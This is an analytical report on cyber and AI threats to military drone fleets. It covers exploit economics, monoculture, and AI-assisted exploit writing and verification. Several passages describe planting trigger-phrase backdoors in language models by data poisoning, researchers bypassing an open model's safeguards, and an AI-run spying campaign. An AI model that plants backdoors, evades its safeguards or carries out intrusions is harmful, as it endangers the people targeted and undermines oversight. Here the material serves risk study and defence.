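Data poisoning can put the same mistake into every copy of a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training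 text, each with a trigger phrase just before a stretch of gibberish.

Models of every size learned from 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

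The work needed therefore stays about the same as models grow, and the attacker has more text to hide the poison in. This matters for an army that uses one language model to summarise reports for all its units. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one, such as leaving one enemy unit out of a summary, might take more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the early stage would survive the safety training that normally follows.

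The number 250 does not apply to the quadcopter's recognition model. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained two detectors to recognise civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They poisoned some of the training pictures with a coloured patch and a false label, so that the detectors would mistake anything near the patch for a truck. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The highest success rate was 52%, with 40% poisoned, but the detector's accuracy score on clean pictures fell from 94 to 72, which an army would probably notice. The detectors also mislabelled many pictures without the patch, so the patch may not have caused all of the successes.

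Several things probably explain the difference. A trigger phrase is the same text every time, whereas a painted symbol looks different with distance, angle and light. A detector also has to both find and name an object, which gives the attack more ways to fail. And armies often train recognition models on small, specialised collections of pictures, which people can check much more easily than billions of words from the internet.

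The percentages exaggerate the contrast. Liezenga and colleagues had only 1,456 pictures, so 30% of them is fewer than 440, which is not so far from 250. They did not test whether the required number would stay constant in a much larger collection.

Results from other work on detectors are mixed. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that poisoned data alone was unreliable even when they greatly increased its share. But in *CIS-BA* (2025), a backdoor triggered by a person holding an umbrella overhead worked consistently in one older detector once about 0.9% of the training pictures were poisoned.

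Dunnett and colleagues had far more success when they assumed the attacker controlled the training process itself. In their main test, the detectors then missed objects with the trigger at least 96% of the time, and two of the three detectors lost little accuracy on ordinary pictures. An attacker could get that control at a company that trains models for others, or by publishing a ready-made model for others to build on. This may be the more serious danger for a fleet, because several drone makers could start from the same ready-made model without knowing it.

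### The monoculture debate

Computer security specialists have long argued about whether everyone should run the same software. In 2003 Dan Geer and six others warned in a report that dependence on Microsoft's software made the world's computers vulnerable to a single attack. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compared this dependence to growing a single crop, which takes ever more energy and fertiliser to sustain.

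Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common products suffer more attacks. They are more attractive targets, and an infection spreads faster among them because the next machine it tries is more likely to be vulnerable. Suppose, for example, that each infected quadcopter sends malicious code to five others. The code can spread through the whole fleet if every quadcopter runs the vulnerable program, but if only one in ten does, each infection causes an average of half a new one, and the outbreak dies out.

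Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, thought that the usual warning about monocultures oversimplified the problem. They considered how attackers would react to different defences and concluded that a monoculture is sensible if the owner combines it with automated diversity. Everyone uses the same program, but a tool varies each copy, for example by arranging its contents differently in memory. The copies do the same job and one team can maintain them all, but an exploit that depends on the arrangement of one copy will fail on most of the others.

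This would make a captured quadcopter less useful to an enemy looking for bugs in the flight software. It would not have helped Viasat, because the modems received commands they were built to carry out, and it would not protect a PX4 drone that accepts commands from anyone. Rearranging a recognition model in memory also does not change its outputs.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors in 2003, later had doubts about the original argument. Running two systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) argues that a single operating system secured by experts is far safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Two systems also provide little diversity compared with the millions of different genomes in a natural population. They might even make things worse because, as Schneier points out, a network is roughly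 as secure as its weakest part.

That last objection depends on whether breaking into one part gives access to the rest. It often does in an office network, where an intruder who gets into a neglected computer can move on to others. If ten designs of quadcopter have separate keys and servers, an enemy who compromises the worst of them gets a tenth of the fleet. If all ten report to one command system, the worst design may be a way into the other nine, in which case the army would have been better off with one good design. The objection is also stronger when a single compromised weapon could do terrible harm, because the army then cares more about preventing any compromise than about limiting how many weapons are compromised.

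A more practical difficulty is finding enough designs that are really different. Bradner (2004) agreed that if an organisation used operating systems from ten unrelated vendors, any one flaw would put only about 10% of its machines at risk, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. Armies can choose from many more drone makers than that, but there are far fewer independent flight programs, processors and families of recognition model than there are drone makers. Bradner's objection therefore applies more to the components than to the drones.

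Geer also came to see advantages both in making all computers alike and in making them all different, as he wrote in ACM Queue. The argument is hard to settle for weapons because no army has published figures comparing how often enemies break into one well-maintained design and into several neglected ones.

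## What could an attacker do with many compromised weapons?

The harm from a compromise depends on what the attacker does with it, however an army divides its quadcopters among designs. The attacker could spy through them, disable them, divert them, or turn them on their owners or on civilians. These options are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, based on how the weapons work rather than on tests.

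### From spying to turning weapons on their owners

Spying is often easy because the quadcopter already films the ground and reports its position. The attacker only has to copy the data, and the army may never find out. But spying on a whole fleet for a year means getting data out unnoticed every day, which could be harder than disabling the fleet once. Encryption can also keep an enemy from watching the video, but it doesn't stop them from jamming the link.

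A diverted quadcopter still flies, but to a place or target that its owner did not choose. An enemy can divert one by spoofing satellite signals, or through what Scharre calls behavioural hacking, which means learning how a system reacts and exploiting those reactions. One of Scharre's examples is from finance. In May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market through fast trading programs, although researchers think several causes combined. This kind of manipulation does not require breaking into a computer. Similarly, an enemy who noticed that the quadcopters always attacked the largest vehicle in view could park an old truck in a field as a decoy. Drawing a quadcopter away from its target is much easier than choosing what it hits instead.

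Turning the quadcopters on their owners is the hardest attack, because the attacker has to keep them working and give them new targets. A model trained to find enemy tanks may not recognise the army's own, so the attacker might have to replace the model or learn where the army's vehicles are. Buildings are easier targets because they do not move. An attacker who wanted to discredit the army could send its quadcopters to the coordinates of a hospital without changing the model.

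### Why disabling takes less than commanding

A quadcopter flies only if its battery, motors, sensors and software all work. An attacker can therefore ground it by breaking any one of them, but needs all of them working to command it.

Flaws also differ in what they let an attacker do. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of secret exploits, distinguishes flaws that only let an attacker put a system out of service from those that let the attacker run code on it. It also distinguishes an exploit from an implant, which keeps the access that the exploit gained and uses it. A flaw that crashes the flight software would be enough to disable a quadcopter. To command it, the attacker would probably need to run code on it, write an implant for that model, and test the implant on a captured copy.

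An accident can make many weapons fail at once, but it is hard to imagine one making them all attack the same target. Eight F-22s, for example, lost their navigation together when they crossed the International Date Line, which nobody had tested for.

A weapon can also cause trouble even if it doesn't work properly or attack anyone. Scharre, crediting the researcher John Borrie, compares an autonomous weapon that ignores commands to a "mad guard dog". Soldiers would have to avoid the area where it was flying, much as they avoid a minefield.

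### What a mass attack would require

To turn thousands of quadcopters on their owners at once, an attacker would need several things to be true on the same day.

The attacker would need lasting access. Code hidden in a single-use quadcopter disappears when the quadcopter explodes or when a routine update overwrites the code, so the attacker would have to keep reinfecting the fleet, perhaps through the update server.

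The attacker would also need a way to trigger the attack. A radio signal or a server command would miss every quadcopter that was out of range or offline. The code could instead start the attack on a certain date or at a certain place, but then the attacker could not easily cancel it if the two countries signed a ceasefire the day before. If the quadcopters attacked at different times, the army could switch off the rest after seeing the first few attack.

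An attacker could strike with the quadcopters only if they were powered, armed and close to something worth attacking. One stored in a crate without a battery can't hurt anyone, whatever software it has.

Finally, the attack would work only if no person or physical barrier stood in its way. A safety pin that a soldier must pull by hand will stop an attack that gets past every software check. Isolating networks can also work. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes an Iranian attack that spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco but did not reach its critical infrastructure, which was on isolated networks. But isolation can fail. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, could get in on a flash drive. It used four zero-day exploits but disabled only about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, and the Iranians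 seem to have repaired the damage within two months.

### From 60,000 drones to 100

These conditions can greatly reduce how many weapons in a large fleet an attacker could use. The table starts with the 60,000 drones that the Pentagon plans to buy from the second Drone Dominance round. The share with live warheads is the minimum in the programme's terms, and all the other shares are assumptions.

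| Condition | Share of the previous row | Drones left |
|---|---|---|
| Planned purchase | – | 60,000 |
| Supplied with a live warhead | 45% (contract minimum) | 27,000 |
| Delivered and not yet used | Two-thirds (assumed) | 18,000 |
| Infected with the attacker's code | Half (assumed) | 9,000 |
| Close enough to a worthwhile target | One-third (assumed) | 3,000 |
| Switched on with the warhead attached | 5% (assumed) | 150 |
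| Not stopped by a person or safety device | Two-thirds (assumed) | 100 |

The attacker could use 100 drones, or one in 600. They could kill many soldiers, but they would probably not defeat an army.

An attacker needs far fewer of these conditions to disable the fleet. If two-thirds of the 60,000 drones are in stock and half of those are infected, the attacker could disable 20,000, which is 200 times as many. The drones would not need to carry warheads or be near targets, and those in storage could fail when soldiers next switched them on. The army might lose a battle as a result, but the enemy's ordinary weapons would cause the deaths.

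The figure of 100 assumes a fairly ordinary moment, but an attacker would choose a better one. The 5% assumes that one drone in 20 is in the air, one for each ground-control set. If each operator could fly ten drones, half of all the drones could be in the air during an offensive, and the attacker could use 1,000. If the attacker had also infected every drone, the number would be 2,000. Several of these shares would probably rise together in a large battle, so multiplying their averages gives too low a number for the worst day. But a single reliable safety device on every drone could reduce the total to zero.

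### Four radar-hunting weapons

The damage also depends on what each weapon can do before someone stops it. Besides the HARM missile and the Harpy, Scharre considers two hypothetical radar-hunting drones that fire missiles and return to base. All four share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Targets it can hit | Time and area | What a person can do after the first mistake |
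|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | One | About four and a half minutes, towards a chosen radar | Stop launching more |
| Harpy | One | More than two and a half hours, over a wide area | Stop launching more, but perhaps not recall those in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone | Several | A wide area, but it attacks only approved targets | Refuse the next target |
| Fully autonomous drone | Several | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | Perhaps nothing until it runs out of missiles or returns |

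Suppose a fully autonomous drone carries four missiles and fires one at a wrong target every hour. It makes four wrong attacks unless its owners can stop it, and stopping it after two hours limits it to two. If nobody stops them, fifty such drones could hit 200 targets, the same number as 200 quadcopters carrying one small charge each, but with much larger explosions.

The Patriot shootings in 2003 show why it matters how quickly a person intervenes. A day after a battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times.

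Scharre's comparison is about a faulty targeting system, so it may overstate how much human approval helps against a hacker. A semi-autonomous drone with that fault will still wait for the operator's approval before firing, but a hacked one might fire without it or show the operator a false picture. A separate device that physically blocks firing until the operator approves would be harder to defeat.

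Reusable drones create another danger because armies can send them on patrol before a war starts. Launching a Harpy is in effect a decision to use force, since it cannot come back. A reusable, fully autonomous drone could patrol a tense border for weeks, and Scharre warns that it might attack a legitimate military target when its commanders did not want to fight. An attacker who wanted to start a war might need to compromise only one such drone.

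### When to use a hidden exploit

An attacker who can disable a fleet today may prefer to wait, because using an exploit usually reveals it. But the longer the attacker waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw and fix it. Axelrod and Iliev modeled this choice.

They call the chance that an exploit still works a year later its persistence (P) if the attacker does not use it, and its stealth (S) if the attacker does. What the attacker could gain by using it, called the stakes (s), varies from year to year. The attacker knows this year's stakes but only the odds of future ones, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. The value of having the exploit is then

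V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G(T) is the average gain when they do, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. Axelrod and Iliev set w at 0.9.

In the simplest example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, and an exploit is half as likely to remain usable the next year if it is used (S, its stealth) as if it is saved (P). If P is 0.1, the attacker should use the exploit immediately, even on a 1, since it will probably be gone next year anyway. If P is 1, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. High stealth favors earlier use, because an attacker who can use the exploit again has less reason to save it.

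An attack that disabled thousands of quadcopters would be hard to miss, so S would be low. Suppose S is 0.1, war comes in one year out of 20, and disabling the fleet is worth 100 in a war and 1 in peacetime. If P is 0.87, the exploit is worth about 20 if the attacker waits for war and about 6.5 if they use it at the first opportunity. Waiting is better whenever P is above about 0.27.

The best public evidence on P is probably Ablon and Bogart's study, which used data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone first discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. If exploits stop working at a steady rate, this average implies that P is about 0.87. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. Building an exploit took a median of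 22 days after a usable flaw was found.

These numbers are very uncertain. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures how often flaws become public, not how often a rival government finds them in secret. The flaws were also not in weapons, but some of Ablon and Bogart's categories are relevant to drones. They call a flaw "immortal" if the maker no longer updates the product, so a drone stored after its manufacturer went bankrupt could stay vulnerable forever. Other flaws disappear when programmers rewrite the code for unrelated reasons, without anyone knowing they were there.

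Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found much shorter lifetimes for most products in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a later RAND study for the US Marine Corps. They estimated averages of 132 days for phones and 268 days for industrial control systems, but about three years for equipment such as routers and servers. They measured each lifetime from the last major software release before the flaw's discovery to the release of a fix, and could include only flaws that somebody had found and fixed. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but neither gives a reliable lifetime for a flaw in a drone.

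The difference would change an attacker's plans. At a steady rate, an average of 132 days gives a P of only about 0.06, so the attacker in the example should use the exploit at once. An average of three years gives a P of about 0.7, so the attacker should wait for war. An army that updates its quadcopters as often as people update phones might suffer more attacks in peacetime, but its enemies would have fewer exploits left when war began.

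Keeping exploits ready is also expensive. Tierney and colleagues estimated that the Marine Corps would have to spend between $125 million and $375 million over five years to have at least five working cyber weapons at all times. That is affordable for a large country but not for most criminal or terrorist groups.

Governments do not always follow the model. Axelrod and Iliev think China made a mistake in 2010 when it cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in new sources, so China could not repeat the threat with the same effect. A country that disabled an enemy's drones over a minor dispute would give the enemy a similar warning.

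The model also implies that a peacetime without attacks is only weak evidence about whether the weapons are safe, because an enemy with a good exploit may be saving it and would look the same as an enemy with none.

### A motive to strike first

An exploit can make war more likely if the attacker who holds it expects to lose it once fighting starts. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, argues that digital systems make an army both stronger and more vulnerable. For example, the makers of one Soviet-designed air-defence missile advertised that a digital upgrade raised its chance of destroying a target from 50% to between 72% and 99%. But the upgraded radar depends on networks and software that an enemy can attack, and its operators may no longer understand it well enough to notice when it is being deceived and override it.

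Schneider thinks this gives both sides a reason to attack first in a crisis. The weaker country cannot win unless it cripples the stronger one's networks, so it wants to do that before the war begins. The stronger country cannot fight well without its networks, so it wants to destroy the weaker one's means of attacking them. Schneider compares this to Japan's dependence on oil in 1941, when an American embargo threatened to leave its navy without fuel and contributed to the decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

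Suppose a weaker country has a 20% chance of winning a war if its enemy's quadcopters work, and a 70% chance if they do not. It has an exploit with a 50% chance of disabling them, but the exploit will stop working once war breaks out, because the enemy will disconnect its servers. Striking first gives the weaker country a 45% chance of winning, compared with 20% if it waits and war comes anyway. If it values peace as much as a 50% chance of winning, it should strike once it thinks the chance of war otherwise is above about 17%.

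Now suppose the enemy has a backup, so that losing the quadcopters raises the weaker country's chance of winning to only 30%. Striking first is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is above about 83%. This fits Schneider's view that armies are most stable when they use digital systems but can still fight without them. Schneider adds in *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions* (2019) that greater centralisation and dependence on data could increase the incentives for instability. A fleet that cannot fly without one central server is both centralised and dependent on data.

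The calculation also explains why a crisis is especially dangerous. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that countries may be tempted to use cyberattacks early in a major crisis, when war seems likely anyway and surprise is most valuable. The same access can be used for spying or sabotage, so a government that found foreign code in its drones during a crisis could not easily tell which the intruder intended, and might assume sabotage.

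All this depends on the attacker's confidence in the exploit. If it had a 10% chance of working and the enemy had no backup, the threshold would again be about 83%. A cautious government might well decide not to start a war that depended on an exploit it could never fully test. Healey (2025), in *Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?*, acknowledges that cyberattacks have long been hard to use for decisive results, though he doubts that this is a complete explanation.

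### Could hacked drones kill a million people?

The most alarming claim is that someone could hijack enough weapons to cause a global catastrophe. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define this as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years. They consider whether terrorists could take over existing fleets through cyberattacks. They think mass killings are possible, but doubt that autonomous weapons will cause a million deaths in the near future.

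One of their reasons was that the world made too few military drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that countries would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. That premise no longer holds. The Pentagon alone has ordered or planned to order about 90,000 attack drones in two rounds, and Ukraine and Russia build millions of FPV drones a year. The forecast may have left out such small, cheap drones, but they are the type most like the weapons in the catastrophic scenario. Maas and colleagues also noted that people bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, and that an attack on this scale could become possible if factories switched to weapons. The war in Ukraine has caused that switch to some extent.

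Their conclusion goes further than that premise supports. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in which drones costing $100 each succeed half the time, so killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones. At that rate, killing a million would take two million drones, all armed and under the attacker's control. If only one drone in 600 is usable at a given moment, as in the example above, the fleet would need 1.2 billion drones. Even if one in 60 were usable, it would need 120 million. An attacker could try to spread the killing over months, but the owners would notice and start switching off their drones long before the attack was complete.

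Current drones also don't fit this scenario well. Most FPV drones need a pilot, so a hijacker would need thousands of pilots or new guidance software. The drones are mostly near the front line and have a short range, so they are unlikely to kill people across several regions. But hijacking does weaken another of Maas and colleagues' doubts, which is that drones may cost more per death than other weapons of mass destruction. A hijacker has to pay for the exploit but not for the drones, which the victim has already bought.

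Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, whose work Maas and colleagues summarise, take the danger more seriously. They argue that as drones get cheaper, swarms could grow large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and that a mistaken command to an autonomous army could do similar damage. Yet they too think drones are more likely to cause widespread instability than a global catastrophe. In separate work, Turchin lists demanding conditions for such a catastrophe, including extremely cheap drones, weak defences against them, and armies that adopt swarms as a strategic weapon. Turchin suggests a price below $1, while the Pentagon hopes to pay roughly $3,000. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely those conditions are, and cheap mass production has so far met only part of them.

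A compromise that killed far fewer people could still contribute to a catastrophe if it helped start a nuclear war. Maas and colleagues think that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone. Scharre recalls that on 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. If hacked drones attacked a nuclear-armed country's forces during a crisis, its leaders would have a harder decision than Petrov's, because the attack would be real and they would have to work out whether the country that owned the drones had ordered it.

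## Does AI make it cheaper to attack a fleet, or to defend one?

The cost of an attack partly determines how many drones an attacker could disable or turn against their owners. If exploits get cheaper, smaller fleets become worth attacking. During 2026, AI made some parts of both attack and defence much cheaper. These savings don't simply cancel out, because a fix protects a weapon only after somebody has installed it.

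### Finding flaws and writing exploits

An attacker has to find a flaw before writing an exploit for it, and there is stronger evidence of a leap in AI's ability to write exploits than in its ability to find flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected defenders. Across about fifteen security tests, most of them on exploit writing, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

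*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos's results on two of the hardest tests. ExploitBench gives a model one of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, along with the patch that fixed it. A program then checks how much control the model's exploit gains. Mythos ran its own code in V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model did this, for two flaws, and it needed special tools. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux operating system's core and other open-source software, with a two-hour limit and some standard protections switched off. Mythos succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

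These results matter for drones because many onboard computers run Linux. They also weaken the case for Birman and Schneider's idea of arranging each copy of a program differently in memory. ExploitBench replays each exploit against several random arrangements, so the exploits that passed worked despite the differences. This might be harder over a drone's radio link, since the attacker would get less information back.

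AI's progress in finding flaws is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already used several other AI tools, so there may have been few flaws left for AI to find, but little drone software has been checked as thoroughly.

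Chinese models can also find many flaws. Zhipu reported that its GLM-5.3 model found 2,436 in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Fewer than half of the flaws were of medium or high severity.

### One exploit after another

Once an attacker has a working method, AI can repeat it cheaply on new versions of the same software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix some time before users receive it, and GLM-5.3 was given only what was public when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, it built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who opened it. Each attack cost about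 $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours.

The researchers had spent more than $100,000 before they reached that price, partly on building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. They regard the failure as only weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded.

This suggests that small differences between software versions give a fleet little protection. If ten brigades each ran a slightly different version of one flight program, an attacker who had beaten the first might beat the other nine at little extra cost. Unrelated programs should still force the attacker to start again, as Chrome did, so AI gives armies more reason to check that their different designs really are unrelated.

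### What stays expensive

Anyone can download Firefox and attack their own copy thousands of times. An attacker who wants to practise on an enemy's quadcopter needs the quadcopter or a good simulation of it. Soldiers at the front can pick one up after a crash, but a large drone aircraft that rarely leaves its own side's airspace is much harder to get. Once an attacker has copied the software from a captured drone, though, they now have less need for the original source code. Ament and colleagues point out that Anthropic has shown Mythos working out security fixes from compiled Windows programs.

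AI also does less to help an attacker get into an isolated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, describes one with 32 steps and about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that an updated version of Mythos completed it in six of ten attempts. But the test starts with the attacker already inside the network, and nobody defends it, so the result is little evidence of whether AI could enter a weapons network with no internet connection.

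Attackers also need to know the enemy's procedures, such as when a brigade updates its quadcopters and what its officers do if some of the quadcopters fail. A language model can search a million stolen messages for this information in a day, but someone still has to steal the messages.

AI makes repeated attempts affordable for an attacker who can reach a network. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the best freely downloadable model it tested, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $4,600, less than the price of two of the Pentagon's new attack drones. But neither model came close to completing the range, and on a defended network each failed attempt might alert someone.

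### Who has these models?

The companies that run closed models can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up these controls, because anyone can download the model and run it privately. How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones therefore affects who can attack.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index that Epoch AI builds from many tests. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between closed models from March (157) and April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a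 few tests.

Open models have kept up since. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest range.

Safeguards on open-weight models have done little to slow attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they attacked Firefox.

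A government that can use its own country's best closed models does not have to wait for open models to catch up, so the gap matters most for smaller countries, armed groups and criminals. Their wait is now shorter than the time a drone might spend in storage without an update.

### How quickly expert opinion dated

*Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, January 2026) reports on a July 2025 meeting in Washington, where about fifty specialists discussed AI and hacking. The participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals still relied on stolen passwords and deceptive emails because these worked and made money. AI agents completed hour-long software tasks about half the time, and longer ones less often.

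That described mid-2025 reasonably well, but it was out of date by the time the report appeared. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists this campaign among several real intrusions, including one in August 2026 in which suspected Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that argues for more spending on such tools, so its conclusions deserve more caution than its list of events.

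By June, Mythos could turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and larger, as Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports. In October so many critical flaws came to light that people called it "Black October", though disclosure also meant that they could be fixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment the risks began to materialise, but also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working".

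These accounts show that AI has changed hacking in general. None of them describes an attack on a weapon, but weapons share much of their software with ordinary computers.

### Can weapons get fixes fast enough?

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they got access to some of them first. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An army also has advantages over its attackers, because it can demand the source code, test on real quadcopters and copy one repair to all 10,000. The specialists in Washington expected AI to help defenders find and patch flaws so quickly that attackers would turn to deceiving people instead. Someone attacking the quadcopters might, for example, send a fake message that persuades a soldier to install malicious software on the tablet.

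A fix helps only if it reaches the weapons before an exploit does, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that building an exploit took a median of 22 days, whereas GLM-5.3 took at most two. The table shows how long a quadcopter would be exposed if the enemy started building an exploit on the day the fix became public.

| Days the army takes to install the fix | Days exposed if an exploit takes 22 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes 2 days |
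|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 21 | 0 | 19 |
| 90 | 68 | 88 |
| 365 | 343 | 363 |

AI makes the biggest difference to an army that used to install fixes just in time. The weapons programme that GAO described, which was supposed to install fixes within 21 days, would go from no exposure to 19 days of it. An army that takes a year was already exposed for almost all of that time. If the army owns its software, it can avoid some of the exposure by keeping each fix secret until every quadcopter has it. That is harder with an open-source flight program, because anyone can read the developers' changes.

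The Pentagon has been slow to maintain even its ordinary networks. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands their defence, said that for three decades the military had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). He said that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold and that AI could chain together minor flaws that defenders used to ignore, so operators could no longer put off repairs. He was not talking about drones, but weapons often get their updates through those networks, and a drone in a crate is harder to update than a server.

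A tenfold increase would be hard to keep up with. In the earlier example of four usable flaws a year and repairs in 21 days, the chance that at least one flaw was unfixed on a given day was 21%. With forty flaws a year, it is 90%. To get back to 21%, the army would have to repair each flaw in about two days. This assumes that the enemy learns of every flaw anyone finds, which is too pessimistic, and that the supply of flaws does not run out. If it does, as may have begun to happen in curl, a few bad years could leave the software much safer.

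Armies could let AI agents install the repairs, but Stanton was wary of this too. If an agent changed a setting that nobody understood, it might cut off the radio of a soldier under fire. Stanton suggested testing changes first on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. An army that skips such tests to save time might break its own quadcopters with a faulty repair.

### Proving that flaws are absent

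If defenders could prove that their software was free of certain kinds of flaws, they would not have to race to fix them. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property for every possible input. It used to take experts years, so few programs were verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with Anthropic's partner Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that many programs use.

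The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. Testing could never establish this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. A separate program called Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

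The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They do not cover code that the tests do not reach. Somebody would also have to repeat the work to cover the same libraries compiled for Arm processors, the type in most small drones.

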